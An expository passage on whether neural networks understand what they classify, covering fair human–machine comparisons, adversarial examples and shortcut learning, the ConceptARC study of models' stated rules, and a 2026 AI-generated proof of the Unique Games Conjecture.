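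Firestone recommends comparing people and machines under similar constraints. One way is to limit the machine, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their artificial eye. People may fail to see a change to an image because of the eye or the screen, which would be little evidence of how the mind classifies objects. Another way is to limit people to a machine's list of labels. A person can say that a pattern looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one, whereas an ImageNet classifier can't give that answer. Where equal conditions would be unfair, Firestone suggests giving each system a version of the task that suits it.

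Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of human eyesight can't be the main explanation. The same search method produced some patterns that people could match to the network's label and others that they couldn't, and there is no reason to think that only the unmatched patterns relied on details people can't see. Networks also fail when researchers change an object's colour or pose, which people can see clearly.

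Firestone's argument is a good defense of networks that mislabel the critics' meaningless patterns, since every available label was wrong. It is a weaker defense for the overturned bus, which the network labeled "snowplow" even though "school bus" was an option, and for the reading test, where the right answer was still in the paragraph.

Firestone also applies the argument to the cat with elephant skin, noting that networks classified such pictures by shape after researchers trained them on repainted photographs. But that training produced a different network. It shows that the design can learn to rely on shape, but it doesn't show that the original network could already do so. The babies needed no training about gravity before the better test. The network that confused waterbirds with landbirds is a closer parallel to them, because it could recognise the same birds on a grey background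 without further training.

A fair comparison can also confirm a difference between people and machines. Firestone's main example is an experiment in which researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge simple drawings. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other, but performed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. People find that last task trivial, and it has only two possible answers, so neither eyesight nor missing labels explains the result.

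The researchers interpreted that failure as a fundamental limit of networks without feedback connections. But it is risky to conclude from a network's failure that its design is at fault. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

### Real patterns that people can't see

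In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether a network's answer to an adversarial example might be less mistaken than it looks. He starts from the finding that non-robust features predict labels in new photographs. Some of these features might be real regularities in the world that people can't perceive.

Buckner compares this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but nobody takes the second seriously. One answer, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that evolution made people notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this doesn't rule out other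 useful patterns, which a network with a different history might find. Many birds, for instance, have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people.

But a pattern can predict something without being a feature of it. A lens flare indicates where the light is in a photograph, but it comes from the lens. Buckner used to get migraine auras when cycling through a certain forest on sunny days. The aura perfectly predicted being in that forest without being a property of the forest. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts and suggests three ways to identify them. Researchers could trace how a network's design produces them, check whether very different methods find the same pattern, and see whether acting on the pattern changes anything else, which taking migraine medicine would not do to the forest.

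The evidence is mixed on whether different methods find the same patterns. Networks of different designs learn many of the same fragile patterns, which is some evidence that the patterns are real. But Li and colleagues found that these patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels, and Nakkiran produced adversarial examples that affected almost no network except their target. Some of the patterns may therefore be real regularities and others artefacts, and we can't tell from the ostrich label alone which kind the altered bus contained.

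In their paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues urge more caution about what such a pattern would prove. They adapt Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for interpreting animal behaviour, to say that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain the result. Rats have poor colour vision, but the rats in their example seemed to tell colours apart in a maze because they could smell the different paints.

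The smell of the paint was a real regularity that the experimenters had not noticed. Buckner's proposal and this version of Morgan's Canon can therefore both be right. A network might detect a real pattern in photographs of ostriches, perhaps one that no person could find, and still lack the ability to recognise ostriches that the test was meant to measure.

Applying the rule requires checking that the shortcut alone could explain the model's performance. Niven and Kao showed that BERT could do nearly as well on a test of arguments when the arguments were missing, so its score on the full test was poor evidence of comprehension. The waterbird network passes a similar check because it recognised birds on plain grey, which it couldn't have done by relying on the background.

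The rule also applies only to successes. The rats' success in the maze doesn't justify crediting them with colour vision, but it doesn't prove that they lack it either. Similarly, finding that a system used a shortcut removes a reason to believe that it understands, but a critic who says it doesn't understand still needs a test that it fails.

### Knowing which features matter

The critics' best reply is that understanding a concept includes knowing which features matter. Bengio suggested something like this when he told Heaven that people draw on a deep understanding of how the world is structured. On this view, mistaking the altered bus for a bird shows missing understanding even if the pattern in the image was real, because a person who noticed the pattern would still know that a vehicle with wheels, windows and rows of seats isn't a bird. The waterbird network's errors also show missing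 understanding, even though it could recognise the birds, because giving a forest background more weight than the duck in front of it is a mistake that understanding should prevent.

*On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) makes this idea more specific. It summarises an October 2018 workshop at which thirty researchers from several fields discussed what understanding involves. They did not agree on a definition, but they listed abilities that seem to accompany understanding in people and animals, including having causal models of objects and situations. Someone with such a model knows that grass feeds a cow but doesn't make it a cow, and can predict that the cow will still be a cow on a beach. The organisers had also asked whether a lack of understanding makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. The summary leaves that question open, although Mitchell had treated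 it as settled in an essay from autumn 2018.

This reply saves the argument about spurious cues, but it also changes what the errors are evidence of. In one version of the waterbird experiment, every waterbird in the training set appeared on water and every landbird on land. Nothing in those pictures indicated whether the labels referred to the birds or the scenery. A person would guess the birds, but only because they already knew about animals and how people name them. The network's errors show that it lacked this knowledge, not that a network couldn't acquire it from other data. A small, balanced set of pictures was enough to correct most of the errors.

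The reply is less convincing for texture, because elephant skin does matter to whether something is an elephant. The critic would have to argue that shape matters more. Whether it does depends on the purpose, since someone sorting hides would reasonably go by the skin.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

If understanding means using the right features, a test should examine the rule a model uses as well as its answer. Researchers had to infer the rules of 2018 classifiers from controlled changes, because those classifiers could not state them. Newer models can describe a rule in words, and Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, used this ability in their study of the ConceptARC puzzles.

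*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". People did far better on them than any of the programs tested. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher than people when it received the grids as numbers. Beger and colleagues asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid, then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit them.

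One puzzle called for removing the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid. The rule from o3, to remove all the smallest objects, did not fit the examples.

Gemini's rule is much like one of Buckner's artefacts. The order of the colour numbers was a real pattern in the model's input, but it came from the way the researchers had encoded the grids. Renumbering the colours could break Gemini's rule but not the intended one. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the abstractions people use, not as incorrect. They found that o3's correct answers came with unintended or wrong rules about four times as often as people's did. This is therefore mainly evidence about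 humanlike understanding. It is evidence about the ability to apply a concept widely only to the extent that these rules would fail on new cases.

The same design can reveal understanding that is not visible in a score. When the models received pictures and had no other tools, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, and the other two models did about as badly. They often misjudged the size of the grid, but a substantial share of the rules they gave still captured the intended idea. Firestone's distinction matters here because a critic who looked only at the 5.6% would have blamed the models' grasp of the concepts for what was partly a failure to see the grid or produce the answer.

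A model's stated rule might not be the one it used. To check, Beger and colleagues compared the models' rules with their answers. In more than 90% of the cases they examined, the grid followed from the rule, whether or not it was correct. This suggests that the models usually used the rules they stated, but a model could also reach an answer one way and then describe another rule that fits it. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the earlier study had collected people's rules only for puzzles they solved.

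Mondorf and colleagues tested the same concepts without relying on models' self-reports. They used ten test grids per puzzle, which gave rules based on accidental patterns more chances to fail. The best model overall got 83% of the grids right for puzzles about the centre of a scene, but 36% for "same and different" and 33% for counting. Internally, the models grouped puzzles by the operation required rather than by broader ideas such as "inside and outside". The models had apparently formed some general concepts, though not always the ones the puzzles were designed to test.

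### From the classifiers of 2018 to deep learning

The case against particular systems is much stronger than the case against deep learning as a whole. Some classifiers and reading programs from 2017 to 2019 plainly used rules that ignored what the task was about. A small network that finds a word in a paragraph by matching phrases doesn't understand the paragraph, and another system's later success doesn't change that.

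The critics' generalization from those systems to the whole method has held up poorly. Broader training improved the recognition of objects in unusual settings and views, and a model trained on repainted photographs relied on shape with no change to its design. Vulnerability to small input changes found by search is the best candidate for a lasting limit, because it has persisted through many designs and defences. But it is also among the weakest evidence about understanding, because logistic regression and nearest neighbour share it and the errors reveal little about the rule the model learned.

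By late 2026 neural systems had also proved famous conjectures. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

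This is hard to explain as a shortcut. There was no existing proof to imitate, and an argument that merely resembles a proof will not pass a checker. The result is strong evidence against the general claim that deep learning can only fill in gaps between its training examples. A critic could reply that a system that uses a checker during its search combines a neural network with symbolic software, much as Marcus recommended. But a checker can only reject bad steps, so something else has to come up with the construction.

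A correct proof doesn't show whether the system thinks about mathematics as people do, or whether it can see what is in a picture. Visual perception was still the main source of models' errors on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.
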